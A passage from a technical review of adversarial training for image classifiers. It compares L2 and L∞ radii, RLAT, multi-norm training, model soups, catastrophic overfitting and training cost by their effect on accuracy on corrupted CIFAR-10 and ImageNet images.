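The two norms can differ much more when there are more weights, because the L1 norm of d weights can be anywhere from 1 to √d times their L2 norm, depending on how evenly the weights are spread. If the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier look like draws from a normal distribution, the ratio is about 0.8√d, and an L∞ attack of 1/255 reduces the margin as much as an L2 attack of 0.17. If only one pixel value has a nonzero weight, the same L∞ attack reduces the margin only as much as an L2 attack of 0.004. L∞ training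 pushes a classifier towards the second case, where resistance to the attack brings hardly any resistance to noise.

A deep network behaves roughly like a linear classifier close to a given image, with the gradient of its margin in place of w. To that extent, the argument suggests that L2 training should have an advantage on noise. The size of the advantage depends on how concentrated the gradients are. If they are spread out, an L∞ radius of 1/255 acts like an L2 radius of about 0.17, which lies within the flat top of the L2 curve, and the two norms should give similar results.

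Like the half-space argument, this one relies on a nearly flat boundary and doesn't cover fog, blur or contrast.

If the linear account is right, most of the L2 advantage should come from the noise corruptions. Kireev and colleagues don't report their plain L∞ network's accuracy on each corruption, so we can't check this directly. The closest substitute is AdvProp, which also uses L∞ attacks. On the three noise corruptions, AdvProp averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for L2 training. On the other twelve, it averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.8% for L2 training. These results fit the linear account, although the clean images in AdvProp's training may well explain part of the difference.

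For other changes in the data, L∞ may be the better norm. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. One feature always agreed with the label, while the other agreed with it in most training examples but not in a balanced test set. A water background is similar, since it usually goes with a water bird. They trained a classifier, perturbed the training data to attack it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. To compare the norms fairly, they made the L2 radius √d times the L∞ radius.

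When the misleading feature was moderately reliable in training, L∞ perturbations made the second classifier depend on it less. The same happened with a very reliable misleading feature, provided the true feature was easier to separate. An L2 attack changes features in proportion to their weights, while an L∞ attack moves every coordinate by the same amount, so the two attacks alter the balance between features differently. Wang and colleagues did not test image corruptions, but their result is a good reason not to assume that L2 is the better norm for every kind of distribution shift.

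### L2 and L∞ after tuning

Kireev and colleagues compared the tuned norms on their own and also combined each with AugMix, with and without its consistency loss. This loss penalises the network for giving different predictions on differently augmented copies of an image.

| Test and network | Best L∞ | Best L2 | L2 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 82.7% | 83.4% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-28-10 | 84.8% | 85.5% | 0.7 |
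| ImageNet-100-C, ResNet-18 | 47.7% | 48.4% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 with AugMix | 87.8% | 88.3% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 with AugMix and consistency loss | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.0 |

L2 outperforms L∞ in four comparisons and ties with it in the fifth. The gaps are small compared with the effect of the radius. Increasing the L∞ radius from 1/255 to 8/255 lowered the score by 8.9 points, about 13 times the gap between the two norms when the radius is tuned for each. A well-chosen L∞ radius also beats the usual L2 radius of 0.5 by 3.3 points.

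None of these comparisons was repeated with different random seeds. If results from L2 and L∞ training vary as much as those from the related method RLAT, which had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. A gap of 0.7 points is then probably real, and the equal gap with a wider network makes this more likely. There is no similar estimate of variation for ImageNet-100, where the accuracies listed by severity give a gap of only 0.5 points.

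The search may have favoured L2 slightly. Between lengths of 0.05 and 0.22, where the best results lie, the L2 grid had five radii and the L∞ grid only two. Trying more radii near the peak raises the chance of a lucky high score, particularly because Kireev and colleagues chose the radii on the test corruptions. When they chose the radii on the benchmark's four extra corruptions instead, L2 led on those corruptions by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet-100.

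Calibration is a better argument for L2, at least on ImageNet-100, where L∞ training made calibration worse and L2 training made it slightly better. The two norms still differed after temperature rescaling, a standard correction that makes all predictions more or less confident by a single factor fitted on clean images. Calibration error after rescaling was 6.5% with L2 training and 10.9% with L∞ training. On CIFAR-10, the norms differed by less than one point both before and after rescaling.

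The results support L2 as the default, mainly because it was never worse in these comparisons and training with it requires no more compute. They don't justify much effort to replace a well-tuned L∞ setup.

Other Lp norms can also be used. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the FGSM step with one that uses an adaptive Lp norm. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 classified 46.8% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 37.3% after FGSM training. Training took 1.02 times as much compute, and no seed showed catastrophic overfitting. It is unknown whether the gain carries over to corruptions, and at the small radii that suit corruptions, FGSM training already works about as well as multi-step training.

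### Limits on changes inside the network

Pixel distances are a poor measure of how much a corruption matters. In L2, for example, the worst brightness change is larger than the worst fog, although fog is much harder for a standard network. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the activations they produce inside a trained network:

d(x, x′)² = Σₗ αₗ ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖₂²,

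where φₗ(x) is the output of layer l and αₗ is a learned weight. On this measure the worst fog is 0.332 from the clean image and the worst brightness change only 0.132, which is the right order. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracked a standard network's error rate across severities better than L2 distance for every group of corruptions except noise.

Adversarial training with LPIPS is expensive, because the attacker has to find an actual image whose activations stay within the limit. The method of Laidlaw and colleagues, Fast PAT, took 9.4 hours on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues dropped the requirement that any real image produce the changed activations. Their relaxed version, RLAT, works in three steps:

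1. Run the clean image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and the outputs of selected layers.
2. For the input and each of these layers, take a step of fixed L2 length along its gradient. The length is greater for layers with more values and smaller for deeper layers.
3. Run the image through again, add all these changes on the way, and update the weights on the resulting loss.

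RLAT is therefore still L2 training, but with limits at several depths. It took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for ordinary L2 training.

It reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C (84.0% averaged over three seeds), compared with 83.4% for one run of L2 training. It was also ahead by 0.4 points with the wider network, by 0.4 on ImageNet-100-C, and by 0.6 with AugMix and the consistency loss. Fast PAT reached 80.6% (82.4% in the paper's breakdown by severity), both below plain L2 training.

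RLAT's improvement over L2 training comes almost entirely from four corruptions. It gained between 2.4 and 4.5 points on each of the three noises and 3.2 on frosted glass. Results on the other eleven changed by less than a point each, and were slightly worse on fog, contrast, brightness and snow. It is a little odd that a method based on LPIPS gains most on noise, the one group where LPIPS was the poorer measure, so the relaxation may matter more than the perceptual distance it is based on.

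A larger L2 radius also helps with noise and frosted glass, but it reduces accuracy on fog more than RLAT does. At an L2 radius of 0.2, accuracy was 83.4% on noise and 71.5% on fog, compared with 84.8% and 76.7% for RLAT. RLAT changes the activations as well as the pixels, which evidently adds some robustness to noise without the full loss of accuracy that comes with a larger pixel radius.

### Training against several norms

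Since no single norm describes every corruption, training against several seems natural. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) compared L∞ training on CIFAR-10 with two ways of doing this. One averages the loss over clean images and three attacks, two in L∞ and one in L2. The other, multi-steepest descent, builds a single attack by taking whichever L1, L2 or L∞ step raises the loss most at each iteration. They then added REx, which penalises variance in the loss between attacks, to encourage equal performance on all of them.

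Their main interest was resistance to attacks, but they also report accuracy on 19 corruptions, the usual 15 plus the four extras:

| Training | Average accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|
| Standard | 21.8% |
| L∞ | 52.3% |
| Average over attacks | 26.5% |
| Average over attacks, with REx | 48.2% |
| Multi-steepest descent | 42.1% |
| Multi-steepest descent, with REx | 51.2% |

Training in L∞ alone had the best average, but the absolute numbers are hard to believe. The standard network scored only 31.7% on brightness, while Kireev and colleagues measured 93.3% with a similar ResNet-18. Even at the worst severity, their standard network averaged 57.9% over all corruptions. The network trained on the average over attacks was 80.0% accurate on clean images but 29.1% on brightened ones. Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain the low scores. One possible cause is a mismatch in how they prepared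 the corrupted images. This could affect some networks more than others, so even the ranking is doubtful.

A separate problem is that multi-steepest descent used radii customary in attack research: 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 10 in L1. The L1 limit allows ten pixel values to flip between black and white, a change with an L2 length of 3.2. The worst change from several sets is at least as harmful as the worst from any one of them, so adding norms at fixed radii makes the training task harder, much as a larger radius does. A fair test would shrink all the radii together and compare the best result with tuned L2 training. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments do not settle which would do better.

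### Random noise from different norms

Random noise also has a shape, and the shape depends on the norm. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, trained networks on noise drawn uniformly from Lp balls. A lower p concentrates the noise on fewer pixels. At the extreme, their L0 noise sets a small share of the values to 0 or 1 and leaves the rest alone. The table gives the change in error relative to standard training, in percentage points, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three architectures:

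| Training noise | Clean error | Error on 19 corruptions | Error without the four noises |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | +0.30 | −4.30 | −0.72 |
| L0.5 | +1.14 | −6.15 | −1.73 |
| L2 | +1.12 | −3.69 | −1.18 |
| L∞ | +1.51 | −2.74 | −0.33 |
| Mixture of L0, L2 and L∞ | +1.79 | −12.95 | −4.78 |

L∞ noise was the least effective single noise type, and the mixture was by far the most effective option. On Tiny ImageNet, the mixture reduced corruption error by 2.81 points, while no single type reduced it by as much as one point.

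The difference between L2 and L∞ here is weak evidence about the norms themselves. An attacker can exploit the corners of the L∞ cube, but random noise almost never lands there. For a linear classifier with well-spread weights, independent noise of equal variance has nearly the same effect whatever its distribution. But the L2 and L∞ noise differed in size, with typical lengths of about 1.0 and 0.64. The shorter L∞ noise still reduced clean accuracy slightly more, which this reasoning doesn't explain. Siedel and colleagues conclude that most random Lp noise with p above zero covers much the same region and is largely redundant. L0 noise is the exception, since robustness to it transferred poorly to and from the other types.

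The mixture may have succeeded because it combined different shapes of noise, because it drew from ten radii for each norm, or both. Each single-norm network had only one maximum radius. Varying the radius should reduce σ-overfitting, so it may account for much of the gain. Training on L2 noise alone at ten radii would separate the two explanations. Siedel and colleagues note that repeated runs may be needed for representative results.

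### Averaging the weights of networks trained in different norms

It is also possible to combine norms after training. Croce and colleagues started with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet against L∞ attacks. They fine-tuned copies of it against L2 attacks, against L1 attacks and on clean images. They then averaged the weights of the four networks, a combination known as a model soup:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1.

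The averaging works because all four networks started from the same one, so their weights still correspond. Croce and colleagues allowed negative mixing weights and tried 460 combinations on 1,000 labelled images from each test set. A soup takes no more compute to run than a single network.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| L∞ training | 76.9% | 55.4% |
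| One soup for eight test sets | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Soup chosen for ImageNet-C | – | 69.3% |
| Average of the four networks' predictions | 81.3% | 68.2% |
| AdvProp | 83.4% | 70.4% |

The soup chosen for ImageNet-C beat standard training by almost five points, but it was selected using labelled corrupted images. Later tests suggested that about 100 images per test set would have been enough for this selection. AdvProp did slightly better than the soup and needed no such selection.

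The best soups for ImageNet-C gave the network fine-tuned on clean images a weight of 0.8 or 1 and used the robust networks as a smaller correction. As corruption became more severe, the best soup shifted away from the clean network, towards the L1 network for pixelation and the L∞ network for JPEG compression. This is the most direct evidence that different corruptions suit different norms.

It is less clear how much of the overall gain comes from mixing norms. Croce and colleagues used attacks with radii of 4/255 in L∞ and 4 in L2, and this L2 radius is far larger than any that has helped on ImageNet-100. Adding a small share of a network trained against such attacks to a clean one may be just another way to weaken adversarial training. A soup of only the clean and L∞ networks, tuned just as carefully on ImageNet-C, would show how much the other norms contribute.

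## How the training procedure interacts with the radius

Besides a radius and a norm, adversarial training needs an attack, a mix of clean and attacked images, a learning-rate schedule and a starting point. Kireev and colleagues measured how the mix affects corruption accuracy. For most of the other settings, the evidence covers only clean and adversarial accuracy, so any conclusions about corruptions are inferred.

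### One attack step or several

At the radii that work best for corruptions, one attack step is enough. Kireev and colleagues used one-step attacks for nearly all their networks, citing an earlier finding that these work as well as PGD when the radius is small enough. They also attacked their best L2 network with 100 steps from five random starting points. It was far more robust than the standard network, so its robustness extended beyond the one-step attack. They did not compare the corruption accuracy of one-step and multi-step training at the same radius, but a large difference would be surprising because both attacks produce almost the same images when the loss is nearly linear.

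The number of attack steps matters a great deal at a radius of 8/255. *SORA* compares several attacks at that radius on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. A pass means running the images forward through the network and the gradient back. The last column gives accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training attack | Passes per batch | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 92.9% | 0.0% |
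| FGSM, one step | 2 | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD, two steps | 3 | 83.8% | 46.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 | 79.4% | 50.6% |

Two steps of PGD are enough to avoid the collapse. Clean accuracy is also 4.4 points higher than with ten-step PGD, so a weaker attack acts somewhat like a smaller radius.

The ten-step attack may therefore have lowered the 73.8% corruption accuracy that Kireev and colleagues measured at 8/255. But even if all 4.4 points carried over to corrupted images, a two-step attack would have given only about 78%, well below the 82.7% at 1/255.

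### Catastrophic overfitting

The FGSM network in the table suffered from catastrophic overfitting, which typically sets in suddenly, often within one pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

*SORA* attributes the failure to the attack's fixed length. Suppose that, along the attack direction, the loss is 0.2 at the clean image, rises to 3 at a distance of 3/255 and falls back to 0.2 at 8/255. FGSM jumps straight to 8/255, where the loss is low, so training does not reduce the peak at 3/255. PGD takes smaller steps and stops at the peak, where the network misclassifies the image.

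Real networks show this pattern. One network that had collapsed during FGSM training classified 91.3% of images correctly under an FGSM attack of 5/255, but only 38.2% under a weaker one of 3/255. Under PGD at 3/255, its accuracy was 0.2%. The paper calls this dependence on the attack's size "epsilon overfitting". It closely resembles the σ-overfitting of noise-trained networks. Kireev and colleagues noted that σ-overfitting is similar to catastrophic overfitting, but left the exact relation for future work.

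The method that gives *SORA* its name varies the length of the attack. After each batch it compares the gradient before the attack, g, with the gradient after it, g′:

v = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and v is 1. If the loss bends, v falls. The method keeps a running average of v and sets the largest allowed step to

α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) ).

The method then draws a separate random step between 0 and α* for each pixel value. At ε = 8/255, the cap of 2ε applies whenever v is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 the method used the cap almost throughout, so the adaptive part did little there. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of small images of bowel tissue, where fixing the largest step lowered PGD accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%. One-step training already produces both gradients, so the method needs no extra passes.

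The radius at which one-step training fails depends on the images and the network. On TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, FGSM training collapsed at 3/255, with 0.3% PGD accuracy compared with 49.6% for ten-step training. FGSM with a random starting point worked on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at 8/255 but failed with a wide ResNet, where PGD accuracy was 0.1%. The best L∞ radius for corruptions on CIFAR-10 is 1/255, a third of the radius at which training collapsed on TissueMNIST. Attacking the finished network with PGD to check for this failure is still worthwhile on an unfamiliar dataset.

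These experiments measure clean and adversarial accuracy, so they don't show how badly a collapsed network does on fog or blur. Its accuracy on corruptions may not collapse too, because random corruptions rarely point in the same direction as the attack.

The networks trained at large radii in the L2 sweep probably did not suffer catastrophic overfitting, which could have distorted the results because the sweep used one-step attacks up to a radius of 1. Kireev and colleagues ran their strong attack only on networks trained at the best radii, so the evidence for the larger radii is indirect. Collapse on CIFAR-10 tends to leave clean accuracy higher than successful adversarial training does, but in their sweep, accuracy on brightened images kept falling up to a radius of 1.

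### Accuracy as the training radius grows

The following CIFAR-10 results from *SORA* show how several one-step methods perform as the radius grows. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, both averaged over three random seeds. N-FGSM adds strong random noise before the attack step, ATAS adapts the step to the size of each image's gradient, and MultiGrad combines gradients from several points around the image.

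| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 48.2% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |

One entry corrects the paper's table of radii, which gives MultiGrad 43.3% at 8/255. The paper's main results list 43.3% as MultiGrad's accuracy under AutoAttack and give 48.2% for PGD.

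For SORA and N-FGSM, which never collapse, clean accuracy falls by 20 and 26 points respectively as the training radius increases from 4/255 to 16/255. The test attack appears to grow with the training radius, so the fall in PGD accuracy partly reflects a harder test. A stronger attack cannot explain the fall in clean accuracy, which matters for corruptions because a network that misclassifies a clean image will rarely classify a foggy version correctly.

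At 16/255, MultiGrad's PGD accuracy is zero for every seed, while its clean accuracy is slightly higher than at 12/255. ATAS deteriorates at a smaller radius and less consistently across seeds, with a standard deviation of almost ten points at 12/255. Judged by clean accuracy alone, both methods would appear to handle large radii unusually well.

### Mixing in clean images

Instead of attacking every training image, one can attack a share s and leave the rest clean. The average loss is then

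(1 − s) · L(x) + s · max L(x + δ).

For a small L∞ radius ε, the worst-case perturbation raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₁, so attacking a fraction s of the training images gives an average loss of approximately L(x) + sε‖∇L‖₁. To first order, attacking half the images at 2/255 is therefore the same as attacking all of them at 1/255. This is only a rough guide, because the first-order approximation accounts for less than half of the gain from adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Still, it suggests that mixing clean and attacked images has mostly the same effect as using a smaller radius.

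Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images attacked, at a range of L∞ radii, and tested them on common corruptions. Attacking 75% of the images worked about as well as attacking all of them, while 50% and 25% did worse. They present the results as curves without listing the accuracies, so small differences are hard to judge. They also state in the main text that 50% and 100% work nearly equally well for L2 training, but the appendix they cite covers only L∞.

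Either way, clean images bring no clear benefit here, unlike in Gaussian noise training, probably because the attacked images are already so close to the originals.

### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

AdvProp also trains on a mix of clean and attacked images, but it keeps a separate set of batch normalisation layers for each kind and shares the rest of the network. Most convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch average from each internal signal and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Clean and attacked images produce different averages, and Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust vision models, that mixing the two kinds of image lowers clean accuracy. At test time, AdvProp uses only the layers for clean images.

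With 94.7% clean and 82.9% corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10, AdvProp was only slightly ahead of ordinary L∞ training on corruptions. The differences from L2 training at a radius of 0.1 are much larger on individual corruptions:

| Corruption | Standard | L2 adversarial | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 88.2% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| Elastic transformation | 84.4% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
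| Frosted glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 77.0% |
| Shot noise | 60.1% | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| Impulse noise | 51.4% | 75.1% | 71.8% |

AdvProp avoids nearly all of the loss on fog but gives up between three and seven points on each type of noise. On contrast, it recovers only about 5 of the 13 points lost. This counts slightly against the idea that the losses on fog and contrast both occur because the network ignores weak patterns. If that were the whole explanation, AdvProp should recover similar shares of both losses.

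It is unclear which part of AdvProp preserves accuracy on foggy images. The clean training images, the separate normalisation and the choice of norm could each contribute. One could test the normalisation by running the same network on foggy images with the normalisation layers meant for attacked images. If accuracy dropped towards 77%, the normalisation would be responsible.

The results for each severity show a similar trade-off. AdvProp was 0.6 or 0.7 points ahead of ordinary L∞ training at the four milder severities, but 1.7 points behind at the worst. Higher clean accuracy helps most when the image is still easy to recognise. AdvProp also takes up to 50% longer to train on the same number of attacked images, because each batch needs an extra pass for the clean images. An average gain of 0.2 points is not worth the extra training time unless fog is a particular concern.

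Kireev and colleagues did not report AdvProp on ImageNet-100. In the model-soup comparison on full ImageNet, a vision transformer trained with AdvProp scored 5.9 points higher on ImageNet-C than one with standard training. Plain L∞ training gained only 0.2 points on ImageNet-100, so AdvProp may be more useful on large photographs than the CIFAR-10 results suggest, although the two experiments used very different networks.

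### Training length and early stopping

If adversarial training runs too long, accuracy under attack can fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) named this robust overfitting and found it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-10, test error under attack was lowest just after the first learning-rate cut, then rose for the rest of training. Stopping at the lowest point reduced the error from 31.1% to 28.4% at an L2 radius of 128/255 (about 0.5). At an L∞ radius of 8/255, plain PGD training with early stopping had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a more elaborate method.

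*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) describes clean accuracy as continuing to improve on both training and test images while adversarial accuracy declines. In the paper's experiments at 8/255, robust overfitting disappeared after the addition of 500,000 extra images with model-assigned labels.

Nobody seems to have published how early stopping changes corruption accuracy. The direction is hard to guess because longer training raises clean accuracy, which should help, but may also increase the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images. At a radius of 0.1 the effect is probably small, since training with a small radius is close to standard training, which often doesn't overfit in this way.

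Whether robust overfitting also hurts corruption accuracy matters more for the customary radii. Kireev and colleagues trained for 150 passes, cut the learning rate tenfold after 50 and 100, and did not stop early. Robust overfitting usually sets in after the first cut, and their 8/255 network trained for another 100 passes beyond it. If the overfitting lowered corruption accuracy, it could explain part of their disagreement with Ford and colleagues about that radius. Saving the network every few passes and scoring each copy on the benchmark's four extra corruptions would test this without using the test corruptions, and would take little compute.

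There are other ways to limit overfitting. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, added several of them one at a time to adversarial training of a Swin-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Added to adversarial training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
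| Nothing | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| RandAugment (random image transformations) | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| Label smoothing (slightly softened labels) | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| Averaging the weights over training | 76.6% | 55.6% |

Each row includes the additions above it. Mixup made by far the largest difference. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered AutoAttack accuracy at every strength tested.

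Liu and colleagues measured corruption accuracy only for the finished network, rather than after each addition. Its ImageNet-C score (100 minus mean corruption error) was 37.1, compared with 45.1 for the same architecture after standard training. So the additions raised both clean and adversarial accuracy, but they did not make up for the loss of corruption robustness from adversarial training. A fair test for corruptions would use a much smaller radius and remove any RandAugment operations that overlap with the test set.

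Changing the training loss at a fixed radius is one of the few other options that have been tested on corruptions. In *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, the proposed method had the highest CIFAR-10-C accuracy at each of the five severities, averaged over all 19 corruptions, but its overall lead was small.

### Raising the radius gradually

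The radius doesn't have to stay fixed during training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, list changing the strength of the attack as one way to make the training images more varied. They also list curriculum adversarial training, which moves from easier to harder examples. A simple schedule raises the radius in a straight line over the first T passes:

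ε(t) = ε_max · min(1, t/T)

With ε_max = 0.1 and T = 50, the radius is 0.05 after 25 passes and stays at 0.1 from the fiftieth pass on.

Without corruption measurements for schedules that increase the radius gradually, the best guide is the fixed-radius sweep, which suggests that a gradual start matters little when the final radius is small. Training at 0.05 throughout scores only 1.5 points lower than training at 0.1, so a few early passes at 0.05 should make less difference. A gradual start could make training at 8/255 more stable, but the network would still have to fit the harder task at the end and would lose clean accuracy as usual.

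Increasing the radius slowly during training might also help to find the best radius. Scoring the network on the four extra corruptions as the radius grows could give a rough curve of score against radius from a single run. The learning rate also changes during the run, so one would need to confirm the peak by training separate networks.

### Starting from a trained network

Adversarial training can also start from a network already trained on clean images. Liu and colleagues did this with Swin-B, a larger version of Swin-S, after pre-training it on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection. Adversarial accuracy rose faster than from random weights, but the final results were almost the same. The pre-trained network reached 77.5% clean accuracy and 57.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 76.6% and 57.3% from random weights. Clean accuracy first dropped and then only partly recovered, which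 Liu and colleagues attribute to the network forgetting what it had learned.

Adversarial training gave lower accuracy when it started from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, than when the same architecture started from random weights. The network initialized from CLIP reached 69.0% accuracy on clean images and 42.8% under attack, compared with 74.7% and 49.7% for the one trained from random weights.

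For corruptions, the main worry is that adversarial training makes the network forget what it learned in pre-training. The pre-trained Swin-B scored 56.4 on ImageNet-C before adversarial training, while the Swin-B adversarially trained from random weights scored 39.3. Liu and colleagues don't report the pre-trained network's score after adversarial training, so it's unclear how much of its advantage remained.

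A small amount of direct evidence from ImageNet-100 suggests that small adversarial perturbations can help a little during fine-tuning, at least alongside noise training. Kireev and colleagues fine-tuned a standard network with adversarial noise training, a method from Rusak's group in which a second network learns to generate harmful noise. This gave 57.7% corruption accuracy, although the generated noise partly overlaps with the test corruptions. Adding RLAT, their layered variant of L2 training, raised corruption accuracy to 58.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 85.3%. Most of the gain came at the worst severity, where accuracy rose by 1.9 points. They searched RLAT radii only up to 0.05 for this combination, compared with 0.2 for RLAT alone.

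Another way to limit forgetting is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. Mao and colleagues include one such method, WiSE-FT, in their toolkit and say the averaged network performs better. Model soups, which improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, also average weights. A natural next experiment would be to average the weights of a standard network and a copy fine-tuned at a small radius.

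### Training cost

Kireev and colleagues timed their ResNet-18 training on one Nvidia V100 GPU:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| One-step adversarial, L2 or L∞ | 1.3 hours | 5.8 hours |
| RLAT | 1.8 hours | 6.2 hours |

One-step training doubles the number of passes but takes only 1.5 to 1.6 times as long, presumably because some of the work, such as loading images, doesn't double.

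The paper gives no time for ten-step PGD, but its table is enough to estimate one. One attack step adds 0.5 hours on CIFAR-10, so ten would add about 5, for a total of about 5.8 hours. On ImageNet-100, the same calculation gives about 23 hours.

The difference in training time between one-step and multi-step attacks matters most when searching for the radius, since each value needs its own network. Training at all eight L2 radii that Kireev and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 takes about 10 hours with one-step attacks and would take about 46 with ten-step PGD. One-step training fails mainly at radii that are too large for corruption robustness, so one-step attacks are usually the right choice for this search.

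## How clean, adversarial and corruption accuracy move together across many models

Researchers have also compared collections of a few dozen to several thousand trained networks, and those with higher adversarial accuracy often have higher corruption accuracy too. This correlation is not evidence about the effect of the radius, because most of the networks were trained at the same radius and differ in architecture, training images or method. It therefore doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 sweeps, where large radii removed the gain in corruption accuracy.

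### Public CIFAR-10 networks in both norms

Croce and colleagues tested the public networks in their RobustBench collection, which then held 39 CIFAR-10 networks for the L∞ track at 8/255 and 17 for the L2 track at 0.5, on CIFAR-10-C. Networks with higher adversarial accuracy tended to do better on the corrupted images, and robust networks tended to beat standard training, particularly in L2. Croce and colleagues present the results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients.

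The L2 advantage is hard to interpret because an L∞ radius of 8/255 allows perturbations with much larger L2 norms than an L2 radius of 0.5 does, and the two tracks also contain different architectures and training methods.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) allows a closer comparison because several groups had trained the same architecture with the same method in both norms. In the "shifted" columns, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C counts for half of the average, and accuracy on four sets of uncorrupted images from other sources counts for the other half.

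| Network and training images | L∞ 8/255, clean | L∞ 8/255, shifted | L2 0.5, clean | L2 0.5, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 only | 85.3% | 67.0% | 90.9% | 74.7% |
| WRN-70-16, extra photographs | 91.1% | 73.2% | 94.7% | 78.8% |
| WRN-28-10, generated images | 87.3% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 75.3% |
| WRN-70-16, generated images | 88.5% | 70.6% | 92.4% | 76.0% |
| WRN-70-16, better generated images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 95.5% | 80.0% |

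The L2 networks lead by 4.0 to 7.7 points on shifted images. More than half of each lead is present on clean images, and about two points come from a smaller drop between clean and shifted images. A smaller perturbation would produce the same pattern in either norm, so these pairs don't show that L2 is better when the perturbations have equal length.

The first two rows also show that a correlation can arise without any change of radius. Adding photographs to the L∞ training set raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points, shifted accuracy by 6.3 and adversarial accuracy by 8.8. Adversarial and corruption accuracy will therefore tend to rise together in any collection that mixes networks trained with and without extra images.

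### What predicts accuracy on corrupted images

Li and colleagues' full collection has 706 networks: 396 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞, 239 on CIFAR-10 at 0.5 in L2, 56 on ImageNet at 4/255 in L∞, and 15 meant to resist other attacks or common corruptions. They took 187 networks from published work and trained the rest themselves, using 20 architectures and several training methods and settings. They fitted their correlations within each of the three main groups, where the radius was constant.

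The study measured both accuracy and adversarial accuracy on corrupted images, two quantities that are easy to confuse. For a foggy photograph, accuracy only requires the network to label it correctly. Adversarial accuracy requires the label to stay correct when an attacker alters the foggy photograph further, within the usual radius. A network can have high accuracy on corrupted images and still fail completely on adversarial accuracy.

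For most corruptions, a network's accuracy on corrupted images has a close linear relationship with its accuracy on clean images, and the same is true of its adversarial accuracy on corrupted and clean images. In both cases R², the share of the variation between networks that the linear relationship explains, is usually above 0.9.

Adversarial accuracy on clean images predicts plain accuracy on shifted images much less well. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. They attribute this to networks that balance clean and adversarial accuracy differently, including many of their own that had high clean accuracy but resisted attacks poorly.

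For example, a WRN-28-10 on their CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 93.6% clean and 64.7% adversarial accuracy, while a much larger WRN-70-16 had 88.7% and 66.2%. The smaller network was slightly easier to attack but 6.6 points more accurate on shifted images. Someone choosing among public 8/255 networks for corrupted images should therefore look at clean accuracy first.

Clean accuracy is a weaker predictor of accuracy under noise, fog and contrast changes, which are also among the corruptions that adversarial training affects most. The fit for these corruptions worsened further as Li and colleagues removed weaker networks from the analysis. Testing on the corruptions themselves is therefore most useful when all the candidate models are already good.

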